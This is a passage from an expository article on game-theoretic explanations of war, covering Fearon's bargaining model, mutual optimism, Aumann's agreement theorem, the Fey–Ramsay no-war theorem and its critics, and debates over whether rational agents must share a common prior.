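# Divergent priors and disagreement about who would win a war, without private information

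## How disagreement about who would win can rule out every peaceful deal

Before a war, each side estimates its own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so two correct estimates would add up to one. When the estimates add up to more than one, political scientists call it mutual optimism. One explanation is that each side knows something encouraging about its own forces that its rival does not. But two rivals might also know the same facts and still expect different outcomes, because they began with different assumptions about how wars go. Scholars disagree about whether rational actors could ever be in that position. If they could, sharing all their information would not necessarily keep the peace, since they might have no secrets to reveal.

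### Why a costly war is a puzzle

The argument about mutual optimism belongs to a theory of war as failed bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this theory has displaced an older one in widely used textbooks. In the older theory, a state goes to war because it wants something and expects to gain more than it loses by fighting. James Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this explains why a state would rather fight than get nothing, but not why it would rather fight than take a deal. Both sides lose something in a war, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war finally produced.

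Fearon's model makes this exact. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, which could be a strip of territory. A peaceful deal gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero and both in the same units as the prize. (A war over something trivial therefore counts as a very expensive war, even if it does little damage.)

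A's expected payoff from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA. A will take any share at least that large. B's expected payoff is 1 − p − cB, so B will accept any deal in which 1 − x is at least 1 − p − cB. Rearranged, that means x can be no larger than p + cB. Both sides therefore do at least as well from peace whenever x lies between

p − cA and p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war (at each end, one side is indifferent). Its width is cA + cB, or somewhat less where the edge of the prize cuts it off. Because fighting always has a cost, avoiding it always leaves the two sides a saving to share.

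Changing the balance of power shifts the range of peaceful deals but doesn't eliminate it. Slantchev's *Rationalist Theories of War* (2014) considers a state, B, that is certain to lose to A. Then p is 1, and the range runs from 1 − cA to 1. B may still get a small share, because it can still inflict losses on A in a war.

The result assumes that the prize is divisible, or that the sides can make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. It also assumes that neither side is so fond of gambling that it prefers a coin toss for everything to a certain half. Even if a range of acceptable deals exists, the sides may still fight. A state may doubt that its rival will keep to a deal once the rival has grown stronger. Fearon counts this commitment problem as a separate rational cause of war, and it can arise between states that agree exactly on the odds.

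### What happens when the estimates differ

Now drop the assumption that A and B agree. Let A put its own chance of winning at p, and let B put *its* own chance at r. If they agreed, r would equal 1 − p. The least A will accept is still p − cA, but the least B will accept is now r − cB. A deal exists only if both minimum demands fit inside a prize of size 1:

(p − cA) + (r − cB) ≤ 1,

or, with the terms rearranged,

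p + r − 1 ≤ cA + cB.

The left side is the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds one, and the right side is the total cost of fighting. Mutual optimism therefore shrinks the bargaining range, but eliminates it only when the excess is larger than the total cost of fighting. Slantchev reserves the term "mutual optimism" for beliefs that eliminate the range, though in the more common, looser sense it covers any two estimates that sum to more than one.

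Fearon illustrates the logic with an example in which two sides have $100 to divide and a war would cost each of them $20. He works through the case in which each side puts its own chance of winning at 50% and the case in which each puts it at 100%. The other rows below use the same arithmetic.

| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Peaceful deals that remain |
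| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | $30 | $30 | A gets anything from $30 to $70 |
| 70% | 70% | $50 | $50 | An even split only |
| 95% | 48% | $75 | $28 | None |
| 100% | 100% | $80 | $80 | None |

Suppose two sides are dividing a $100 prize, and war would cost each of them $20. If each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and either would prefer any offer above that to fighting. If each thinks its chance is 70%, the estimates sum to 1.4, and the excess of 0.4 times the $100 prize equals the combined $40 cost of war. Only an even split is left, and both sides are indifferent between that and war. If each is certain it will win, the two sides together demand at least $160, so no split of the $100 is acceptable to both.

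*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) notes that mutual optimism doesn't require both rivals to think they are the favourite. The term suggests that it does, which is why the row with 95% and 48% is included. In that row, B thinks it will probably lose, but considers this much less likely than A does.

Neither side can put its chance of winning above 100%, so the sum of their estimates can exceed 100% by at most 100 percentage points. If their combined costs of war equal the full value of the prize ($50 each in this example), a peaceful deal is possible however much they disagree.

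Fearon argues that rational states know there is only one true probability of victory, whatever it is, and so know that some deal would be better for both of them than war. They can know this and still disagree about which deals qualify. Suppose the true odds are even, so that any deal giving A between $30 and $70 is better for both sides than war, but each side is certain it will win. A thinks the range is $80 to $100 for A, while B thinks it is $0 to $20 for A. Each can accept that a range exists and conclude that the other is wrong about where it lies. Whether A should reconsider after learning of B's confidence depends on what A thinks that confidence is based on.

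### Where the disagreement comes from

The idea that such disagreements cause wars is older than the model. In *The Causes of War* (1973), a survey of some three centuries of conflicts, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Leaders on both sides mostly went to war expecting to win, and at least one of them had to be wrong. In passages quoted in a review for the Hoover Institution, Blainey adds that war is the most reliable test of who is stronger, which is why an orderly peace usually follows it.

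The inequality makes this claim more precise by showing that a disagreement smaller than the costs of war leaves room for a deal. Disagreement about strength also isn't necessary for war. Fearon shows this with a case in which A and B agree on the odds, but A does not know how much B minds the cost of fighting. A may then gamble on a large demand and find that B would rather fight. Blainey therefore identified one of several routes to war, but it is the only one in which the two sides' beliefs about who would win can rule out every deal by themselves.

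How could two states come to hold such beliefs? Fearon distinguishes three sources.

Blainey himself stressed emotion, writing of "moods which cannot be grounded in fact." Leaders believe their own side's rhetoric about its soldiers' courage or surround themselves with people who agree with them.

Disagreement can also arise because the world is complex. Military analysts in two countries may look at the same technologies, doctrines and tactics and reach different conclusions about how a battle would go. Slantchev gives the example of a state that has committed itself to attack and trusts its offensive power, facing a rival that has developed defensive tactics and trusts those. Their forecasts can conflict even if neither side is hiding anything.

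The remaining source is private information, meaning facts relevant to the dispute that only one side knows. A government usually knows more than its rival does about its own war plans, the state of its troops, and what its allies have promised.

Of these, Fearon accepts only private information as a fully rationalist explanation. He relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's doctrine that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. If that is right, two staffs that disagree about identical facts must differ in how well they handle a hard problem. Fearon calls this bounded rationality. He finds it entirely plausible as a description of real governments, but it does not meet the strict standard for a fully rationalist explanation.

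Private information alone does not explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal, because they could in principle pool what they know, agree on the odds and find one. Fearon argues that they have reasons not to. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival discounts such claims, and a strong state may lose its advantage by proving its strength. Slantchev cites China, which secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in 1950. If the United States had seen them, it would probably have stayed out of the North, but it might instead have bombed them.

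Near the end of the article, Fearon qualifies his verdict. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes infer that an adversary who refuses to back down is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. He concluded that bounded rationality might be a more important cause of disagreements about relative power than private information, the only cause his strict theory recognises.

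### The same evidence from different starting points

*The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2005) discusses two countries that watch a new weapon being used in a war between other countries. Call the two countries A and B, and suppose the weapon is a missile that A owns. Both agree that A would win a war against B 95% of the time if the missile can get through defences like B's, and 5% of the time if it cannot. They disagree about how likely it is to get through. Before any reports arrive from the war, A puts the probability at 50% and B puts it at 10%. These are their priors, the probabilities they assign before taking the evidence into account.

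Then the missile gets through in the foreign war. A and B agree that this is three times as likely to happen if the missile can beat such defences as if it cannot. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each of them multiplies its odds by three. A's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, and B's rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. These probabilities are their posteriors, the ones they hold after updating.

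In the dispute over $100, where war costs each side $20, A gave itself a 50% chance of winning before the report and B gave itself 86%. Their minimum demands were $30 and $66, so a deal was possible with $4 to spare. After the report, each side gives itself 72.5% and demands at least $52.50, so no deal is possible. Both sides learned the same thing from the report and updated correctly. A second report of the same kind would move them to 90% and 50% on the missile, and a deal would again be possible with $4 to spare.

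Slantchev derives a general rule for any case with two possible states of the world. The excess optimism, p + r − 1, equals the gap between the two sides' beliefs about the uncertain fact, multiplied by the difference that fact would make to A's chance of winning. After the first report, the excess optimism is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which exceeds the total costs of 0.40. An untested weapon that might decide a war is dangerous in this respect because even a moderate disagreement about it produces a large disagreement about who would win.

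Suppose instead that A had fired the missile on a closed test range and kept the results to itself. Those results would be private information. Both sides might know of the success in the foreign war, but it is common knowledge only if each also knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Observers from A and B who watched the strike in plain view of each other would have common knowledge of it. If each government had heard of it only from its own spies, both would know of it, but neither could be sure that the other did.

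The example stipulated that A began at 50% and B at 10%, but the explanation for their disagreement depends on where those numbers came from. If A's analysts had once read trial reports that B's had never seen, the gap comes from earlier private information, and Fearon's account covers it. If B's analysts misread a file that both staffs had, the gap is a mistake. The disputed possibility is that the gap is neither of these, and that A and B have different priors in the strict sense, meaning that their starting probabilities differ and no difference in information explains why.

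Smith and Stam (2006) defend models of war in which rational actors disagree in this way. They were answering Fey and Ramsay, who ask what such a prior could represent other than education, culture or experience, all of which are information of a kind. The question has since come up in research on artificial intelligence. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model and lists differences in how AIs and humans analyse information among the possible causes of conflict. In both settings, the challenge to Fearon's verdict is whether two actors who share all their evidence and reason from it without error can still disagree about who would win by more than the war would cost them.

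## What the theorems say about rivals who share a prior

Under the common prior assumption, also called Harsanyi's doctrine, rational actors can disagree only because they have private information. Since the 1970s, game theorists have shown that even this disagreement is hard to sustain, because a rational actor can learn from the mere fact that someone disagrees. Political scientists have argued over whether the same reasoning rules out wars caused by mutual optimism.

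Aumann (1976) proved the founding result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people rely on quite different evidence.

### Why the estimates have to match

The framework starts with a list of possible states of the world, each a complete description of one way things might be, including who would win a war. An actor's knowledge sorts these states into groups called cells. The actor knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell which state in that cell is the true one. The cells make up the actor's information partition.

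Fey and Ramsay, in their comment on Smith and Stam, give an example with six equally likely states of the world. Country A would win a war in states 1 and 2, and country B would win in the other four. The two countries have different military histories and advisers, so they sort the states differently.

| Country | Its cells | Its estimate of A's chance of winning, cell by cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
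| A | {1}, {2, 6}, {3, 4, 5} | 1, 1/2, 0 |
| B | {1, 3}, {2, 5, 6}, {4} | 1/2, 1/3, 0 |

The true state is 2. A knows only that the state is 2 or 6, so it puts its own chance of winning at 1/2. B knows only that the state is 2, 5 or 6, so it puts A's chance at 1/3 and its own at 2/3. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 7/6. If their combined costs of war would be less than a sixth of the prize, no peaceful deal satisfies both.

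These estimates are not common knowledge. A thinks the state may be 6, and in state 6 B could not rule out state 5. In state 5, A could not rule out state 3, and in state 3, B could not rule out state 1. Such a chain, starting from state 2, can reach all six states. The states it can reach form one cell of the meet of the two partitions, the finest partition whose cells never split a cell of A's or B's. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the meet's cell that contains the true state. A's estimate is 1/2 in only two of the six states, so Aumann's theorem does not apply and the disagreement can persist.

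Suppose that both estimates are common knowledge, with A's equal to a and B's equal to b. Let M be the relevant cell of the meet. The proof has three steps.

1. M consists of whole cells of A's partition, and A's estimate is a in every one of them. The probability of the event across M is a weighted average of its probabilities in those cells. An average of equal numbers is that same number, so the probability across M is a.
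2. M also consists of whole cells of B's partition, and B's estimate is b in every one of them. By the same averaging, the probability across M is b.
3. A and B share a prior, so the event has only one probability across M. Therefore a = b.

Two sides that share a prior can still disagree about who would win when each knows the other's estimate. Aumann shows this with an example that has four equally likely states. Suppose A wins in states 1 and 4. A can tell only whether the state is in the pair {1, 2} or the pair {3, 4}, and B can tell only whether or not it is state 4. If the true state is 1, A puts its own chance of winning at 1/2, and B puts A's chance at 1/3. A knows B's estimate, because it would be 1/3 in both of the states that A considers possible. B knows A's estimate, because it would be 1/2 in any state. But B does not know that A knows B's estimate, because B cannot rule out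 state 3, in which A would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1. Two governments that had learned each other's estimates from spies could be in this position.

### How much talk it takes to agree

Stating the estimates openly changes this. In the six-state example, suppose A announces that it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B knows how A sorts the states, so it knows that A would have announced 0 in state 5. B therefore rules out state 5, which leaves states 2 and 6, and puts its own chance at 1/2 too. Although A has disclosed only its estimate and none of its evidence, the sum of the two sides' estimates has fallen from 7/6 to 1, which leaves room for a deal however little a war would cost.

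Suppose two sides take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what it hears. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this exchange always ends in agreement if the sides share a prior and their partitions are finite. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, explains that as long as the estimates differ, the announcements must still rule out some states, and there are only finitely many to rule out.

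Rivals can be moving toward agreement even while their announced estimates stay the same. In Aumann's four-state case, A first announces 1/2, and B learns nothing from this. B announces 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4 but leaves A's estimate at 1/2. When A announces 1/2 again, B can rule out state 3, because A would now have announced 0 in that state, and B moves to 1/2. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number of rounds, one can construct a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round and then agree.

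They also showed that the agreed estimate can differ from the one the sides would have reached by pooling their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, A and B each see a different one, and A wins if the coins match. Each side announces 1/2 whatever it has seen, so they agree at once, even though pooling their evidence would reveal the winner. Such cases are rare. With probability 1, the two sides reach the pooled estimate in a single step.

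Even with a shared prior, two sides' estimates can also diverge for a while after both learn the same fact. Fey and Ramsay regroup their six states so that A cannot tell apart 2, 5 and 6, while B cannot tell apart 2, 3 and 5. The true state is still 2, and both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. Then both learn that the state is not 3. A had already ruled that out and stays at 1/3, but B moves to 1/2. So when two governments draw different lessons from the same foreign war, a historian cannot conclude that their priors differed, because they may have combined the news with different private information.

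People who share a prior can reach approximate agreement without exchanging an impractical number of messages. The computer scientist Aaronson proved this in *The Complexity of Agreement*, though he had expected to find the opposite. For two people's estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under the shared prior, they need to exchange at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, and two bits per message are enough. This bound does not depend on how much they know. To come within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²), or 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. For N people who talk through a network, the bound becomes Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one person to another.

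The bound covers only rough agreement. *The Communication Cost of Agreement* points out that exact agreement can require both sides to send everything they know. The bound is also probabilistic, and in some unlucky situations even rough agreement takes a number of steps that grows with the amount each side knows. Aaronson gives a procedure for people with limited computing power, but the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion with the values above. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to many agents and many tasks, and finds that the exponential complexity of the task space limits agreement even among capable agents who want to cooperate.

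If two people reason in this way, neither should be able to predict the direction in which the other will next disagree. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should not expect him to move only to 10%. Aaronson observes that real disagreements hardly ever look like this. Fearon failed to find leaders who clearly revised their view of a rival's strength when it refused to back down, which also suggests that real disagreements rarely follow this pattern.

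### From talking to fighting

The results so far depend on each side reporting its estimate honestly and trusting the other's report, but rivals on the edge of war have reasons to bluff. Fey and Ramsay (2007) avoid this problem by asking what each side can learn from the other's decision to fight.

In a dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result. Each then says whether to play, without knowing the other's answer. If both agree, the player with the higher roll gains 1 and the other loses 1, while a tie gives both 0. Each player also pays a cost c, which is less than 1/6, when the game is played. If either declines, both get 0.

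If Alice considers only her own die, she will play with a 4 or more. A 4 beats three of Bob's six possible rolls and loses to two, so it is worth 1/6 − c on average. With a 3 she would expect to lose. But she can play only if Bob agrees, and he will refuse if he rolls a 3 or less. The table shows what her roll is worth as she takes more of this reasoning into account.

| Rolls with which Bob agrees to play | Value to Alice of a 4 | Value of a 5 | Value of a 6 |
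| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any roll | 1/6 − c | 1/2 − c | 5/6 − c |
| 4, 5 or 6 | −2/3 − c | −c | 2/3 − c |
| 5 or 6 | −1 − c | −1/2 − c | 1/2 − c |
| 6 only | −1 − c | −1 − c | −c |

If Bob plays only with a 4 or higher, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she stops playing with it. Bob stops for the same reason. Once both play only with a 5 or a 6, a 5 can at best tie, so they stop playing with that too. If each plays only with a 6, every game is a tie in which both pay c, so neither plays at all. This is true even if both have rolled a 6 and each thinks the other very likely rolled less.

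The general theorem replaces the dice with whatever private information two countries have about their armies and allies. It rests on these assumptions:

- The countries share a prior and process their information rationally.
- War happens only if both choose to stand firm. Either can choose a settlement instead.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the state of the world, but not on which country asked for it or on how they behaved in the crisis.
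- War is a public event, so whenever it happens both countries know that it is happening.

Under these assumptions, there is no equilibrium in which war occurs. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own.)

The proof uses Aumann's averaging again. Suppose there were an equilibrium with war, and let W be the set of states in which war happens. Because war is public, W consists of whole cells of each country's partition. In each of A's cells within W, A must expect at least as much from fighting as from the settlement, or it would choose the settlement. Averaged over all of W, A's chance of winning must therefore be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. The same holds for B. The two chances of winning sum to 1, because one side wins, and the two shares of the settlement also sum to 1. Adding the two conditions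 therefore implies that 1 is at least 1 plus the total cost of the war, which is impossible if that cost is positive.

This goes further than Aumann's theorem in one respect, because the two sides need not know each other's estimates, only that both are willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this informally with a hot line. If it is common knowledge that two countries are about to fight, and they can still telephone each other, at least one will want to call with a proposal the other will accept.

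Economists had already found the same thing in markets. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) and others developed no-trade theorems, under which two people cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset. In Aaronson's example, a buyer who is offered a share for $50 should infer that the seller probably knows something that makes it worth less. The result covers only trades based purely on a difference of opinion, since a seller might otherwise need the cash. Fey and Ramsay extend it to cases where the alternative to the gamble is also uncertain, since countries may not know what a settlement would bring.

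The theorem also holds when leaders reason poorly in some ways, such as sometimes ignoring bad news or failing to draw conclusions from silence, provided that they never rule out the true state and that their information keeps a certain nested structure. The crucial inference is about the opponent. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) models players who neglect the link between a rival's strength and how a war with it would turn out.

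In the simplest version of the model, a player has resources of either R or nothing, with equal probability. The winner of a war takes everything both sides own, less a cost, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose R is 100, the cost is 5, and a rich player beats a poor one 90% of the time and another rich player 50% of the time. A rich player who reasons correctly values war at 91.5 and prefers peace, which is worth 100. A naive rich player overlooks that the rivals with the most to take are also the hardest to beat, so he multiplies his average chance of winning, 70%, by the average spoils after the cost, 145, gets 101.5, and prefers war.

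### Low offers that end in war

Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that the theorem excludes war for a reason unrelated to optimism. The 2007 model lets either country impose the settlement on the other. In their example, each side would win a war half the time at a cost of 1/4, so fighting is worth 1/4 to each. Suppose the settlement gives A 4/5 and B 1/5. B would rather fight, but if B stands firm, A chooses the settlement and B has to accept it. Both sides know everything, so neither is optimistic, yet the model forces B to accept less than it could expect from war.

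They raise a similar objection to the hot line. Suppose that A can prolong the talks whenever B rejects an offer, and that B cannot attack while talks continue. If A is content with the status quo, it will keep talking forever and concede nothing. Every equilibrium is peaceful, but only because B cannot fight without A's permission. In a real crisis, a state that wants to avoid war has to offer terms that its rival prefers to war.

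Slantchev and Tarar therefore use a standard bargaining model, in which A makes one offer and B either accepts it or fights. B knows whether it is strong or weak, but A does not. Say that a strong B would win 80% of the time and a weak B 40% of the time, and that war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. A strong B then accepts nothing less than 0.7, while a weak B accepts 0.3. B currently has less than 0.3, so it will fight unless A offers more. A has two sensible choices:

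- It can offer 0.7. Both types of B accept, and A keeps 0.3 for certain.
- It can offer 0.3. If B is weak, it accepts and A keeps 0.7. If B is strong, it fights, and A can expect a 20% chance of the prize less its costs, which is 0.1.

Let q be the probability that A assigns to B being strong. The low offer is worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.7 − 0.6q to A, which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 2/3. In general, this threshold is the gap between B's chances when strong and when weak, divided by that gap plus the total cost of war, which here is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. When q is below the threshold, A makes the low offer, and war follows if B is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when q is below the threshold and B optimistic when B is strong. With those definitions, war happens in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic.

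Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that this is true by definition. The threshold marks the point at which A starts making low offers, and A's own chance of winning plays no separate part in it. The example supports their objection. If q is 0.4, A puts its own chance at 44% and a strong B puts its own at 80%. Together these exceed 100% by 0.24, which is more than the total cost of 0.2, so no deal satisfies both. If q is 0.6, A puts its chance at 36%, and the excess is only 0.16. Both sides would then be better off with any deal that gives B between 0.70 and 0.74 than with a war. A still makes the low offer, which can lead to war, because that gamble is worth 0.34 to it and the safe offer only 0.30.

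They also doubt that B can count as optimistic in this model, since only A is uncertain and B knows the true odds. They show that war and optimism no longer match exactly if B is even slightly uncertain about A's strength. A weak B must then sometimes reject the offer and fight. These rejections become rarer as B's uncertainty shrinks, so the result undermines the "if and only if" but not the basic mechanism, in which a low offer that A makes under uncertainty can end in war.

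It is less clear whether A remains optimistic once the war is about to begin. In the model with two types, B's refusal proves that B is strong. A would then offer 0.7 if the rules allowed a second offer. Fey and Ramsay had argued in 2007 that such wars happen because the structure of the game locks A into fighting. Slantchev and Tarar answer with a model that has three types of B. Suppose these types win 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, A thinks them equally likely, and the costs are still 0.1. A's best opening offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A thinks the middle and strong types equally likely. If A could make one more offer, it would risk war again by choosing 0.40, which is worth 0.375 to A, over the safe 0.65, which would leave it with 0.35.

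Slantchev and Tarar also argue that a crisis differs from a market in what people want to reveal. A trader with good private information wants to hide it, but being willing to trade reveals some of it. In a crisis, a strong state wants its rival to recognise its strength, and a weak one gains by bluffing, as Fearon noted. Standing firm could therefore mean either strength or a bluff, so the smooth unravelling of the dice game does not occur. The rival learns something only if standing firm carries a real risk of war, which a weak state would be less willing to run.

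This is a good reason to doubt that the 2007 theorem describes actual crises, and Fey and Ramsay largely accept that it does not. In their 2011 paper, they describe the 2007 setting as a thought experiment, built so that mutual optimism should cause war there if it can cause war at all.

### Wars that one side can start alone

Fey and Ramsay later drop the requirement that both sides consent to war. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), either country can start a war, and peace gives each country half the prize. Each has private information about its own strength. A country counts as optimistic if, on that information alone, it expects more from war than from peace.

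In one example, a country may be able to attack with a new weapon such as poison gas, may be able only to defend against it, or may have neither ability, and the three types are equally likely. An attacker beats a country with neither ability 90% of the time but beats a defender only 30% of the time. All other pairings are even. Averaged over possible opponents, attackers and defenders each have about a 57% chance of winning, and countries with neither ability have about a 37% chance. Attackers and defenders are therefore optimistic if war costs less than 1/15 of the prize.

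In the only equilibrium, attackers choose war and the others do not. A country's choice matters only if its opponent does not attack, so it should calculate its chance of winning on that assumption. An attacker's opponent is then either a defender or unprotected, and the attacker has a 60% chance of winning. A defender's chance is 50%, which is too low to justify the cost of war. Two defenders therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic, while an attacker fights an unprotected country that expected to lose. In this example, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

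In the other example, pessimists go to war. One country in three has a weakness that a sound country can exploit, which gives the sound country a 65% chance of winning. All other pairings are even. A sound country's average chance is 55%, so if war costs between 0.05 and 0.15, no country is optimistic. Peace is one equilibrium. In another, every sound country attacks. Sound opponents would attack it anyway, so its decision matters only against weak opponents, which are worth attacking. War then breaks out in eight of nine pairings.

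A general proof supports these examples. It covers equilibria in which countries do not randomise, and shows that if either side can start a war, any such equilibrium with war includes some state in which war happens without mutual optimism. One-sided optimism is a better predictor: war has some chance of occurring in every equilibrium without randomisation if and only if at least one possible type of one country is optimistic. Fey and Ramsay compare this to the light in an office that two students share. The light may be on when both are in, but either can switch it on alone, so the presence of both does not explain why it is on. In the main examples, however, the peaceful division is fixed in advance, so a country that fears attack cannot offer its rival more to prevent it. These examples therefore leave out the concessions that matter most to Slantchev and Tarar.

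Both camps attribute disagreement to private information. Fey and Ramsay assume a shared prior. Slantchev and Tarar's model also has one, since A and B agree on how a strong or a weak B would fare and differ only because B knows which it is. If B could prove its type, A and B would no longer disagree. The camps dispute how much private information a crisis reveals and whether a state will gamble on the rest.

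The proof of the 2007 theorem relies on the shared prior when it averages A's chance of winning and B's chance of winning over the same set of states, using the same probabilities, which makes the two averages sum to 1. Suppose instead that neither side has private information, but each side's prior makes it the favourite. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness to fight, because each already knew the other's opinion and the evidence behind it. The averages now sum to more than 1, and if the losses from war are small enough, the contradiction that ruled out war no longer arises. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that priors which differ for reasons other than information may allow war in their model. Their theorem does not settle whether rational actors could have such priors.

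## Whether rational agents must share a prior

Harsanyi's doctrine implies that two governments cannot disagree about who would win a war if they have the same information and reason about it without error. Most economic models assume the doctrine without comment, but its defenders have had trouble deriving it from anything more basic, and some critics doubt that it has a clear meaning.

### Same evidence, same beliefs

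Harsanyi used the assumption in the 1960s to analyse games whose players are uncertain about each other, such as two states that each know only their own strength. He imagined a lottery that first assigns each player a type, say strong or weak, with odds that everyone knows. These odds are the common prior. Each player then sees its own type and uses Bayes's rule to work out the probabilities of the other's type. Aumann (1987) recalls in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that Harsanyi also considered players who believe in different lotteries, which he called the "inconsistent case".

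Aumann gives a full defence of the doctrine in the same paper. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities (how much the person wants each outcome) from their choices. Economists let utilities differ freely between people, which raises the question of why probabilities should not differ too. Aumann answers that tastes are personal in a way that estimates are not. People ask experts how likely something is, but not what to like, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. He sees no rational basis for two people to hold different probabilities if they have always received the same information.

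A general who rates an army more highly because it is his own is making a mistake. But wishful thinking is only one cause of disagreement, and two military staffs could both avoid it and still weigh the same evidence differently.

Savage liked to point out that after enough observations, all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions. In the missile example, the gap between A and B is 50 percentage points after one success abroad, 21 after three and 3 after five. So priors matter most for a new weapon and would hardly matter for one with a long record.

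Aumann also argues that theorists lose a great deal by giving up the shared prior. In his example, two players choose at the same time, and whatever one gains the other loses. Each has one safe option and two risky ones. If both play safe, the second player pays the first 1. If only one plays safe, that player wins 2 from the other. If both take risks, the first player wins 9 from the second if their choices match and loses 9 if they do not. Rational players with a shared prior both play safe. But suppose the first player thinks a match has a probability of 2/3, and the second thinks a mismatch does. Against a risk-taker, each then expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 by taking a risk and only 2 by playing safe. Both therefore take risks, and both expect to profit even though their gains must sum to zero.

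Aumann objects that different priors obscure the conflict of interest that game theorists want to study, because two players can both expect to gain from a contest in which only one of them can. The objection is weaker against a theory of war, because Blainey thought he saw rivals with such expectations in the historical record.

### How an agent came by its prior

A prior that is not a product of information must still have an origin. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Common Priors*, remark that it would be strange if rational beliefs could depend on arbitrary features of the agent's starting point. Robin Hanson developed this intuition into a formal argument. In standard models every agent's prior is common knowledge, so no agent can be uncertain about how it came to have its prior. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an imaginary earlier stage at which agents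 do not yet know which priors they will receive. He calls an agent's beliefs at that stage its pre-prior. His condition of pre-rationality requires an agent's prior to equal its pre-prior updated on which agent received which prior.

Suppose that A's prior gives A a 90% chance of winning a war and B's prior gives A a 10% chance. Suppose also that A believes a coin toss decided which of them got which prior. Three statements then conflict:

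1. Given the actual assignment of priors, A's pre-prior must put A's chance of winning at 90%, because that is the prior A received.
2. Given the opposite assignment, A's pre-prior must put A's chance at 10%, because A would then have received the other prior.
3. A coin toss has no effect on armies, so A's chance must be the same under both assignments.

A can avoid the contradiction by giving up a prior that depends on the toss. Otherwise it must claim that the toss was somehow correlated with the strength of the two armies.

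Hanson shows that an agent whose prior differs from other people's must think itself privileged. It must believe that its own prior would have been different only if the odds had really been different, and that other agents' priors are informative only to the extent that they vary with its own. For example, suppose two astronomers know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute their disagreement to inherited temperament, it is hard for them to justify it, because the rules of genetic inheritance are the same for both and have nothing to do with the size of the universe.

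Military doctrine raises the same difficulty. An officer may trust the offensive because he trained in a country that teaches it, and admit that he would have trusted the defensive if he had trained across the border. He violates pre-rationality unless he thinks his country's academies are better at finding out what works. He may have good reasons to think so, such as the wars they studied, but those reasons are information that he could share with the other side.

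Hanson's result does not require every pair of rational agents to share a prior. Pre-priors can differ, so agents may disagree about where their priors came from and keep the disagreement that follows. The result also does not determine which prior A and B should adopt, since they would satisfy it by both moving to 50% or both to 80%. An agent can also obey Bayes's rule without being pre-rational.

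One can also object that all justification stops somewhere. Nobody reached their starting assumptions by unbiased steps alone, so a suspicious origin is not by itself a reason to abandon them. This is a fair defence of assumptions that nobody can do without, such as some trust in one's own memory. It is much less convincing as a defence of a state's forecast that it would win a war, when its rival reached the opposite forecast in the same way.

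### A time before all information

The common prior seems to require an imaginary stage at which the actors have beliefs but no information. The economist Faruk Gul attacks Aumann's defence of the common prior on this ground in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). He argues that if the model merely represents what people believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, the earlier stage is meaningless, and that if the earlier stage is supposed to be real, the approach is no longer Bayesian.

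*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* (Dekel and Gul, 1997) illustrates the first half of the objection with an example that is easily adapted to A's missile. Both governments know that the missile works, but neither knows whether the other knows. A model of their beliefs needs four states.

| State | Does the missile work? | Does A know that it works? | Does B know that it works? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
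| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

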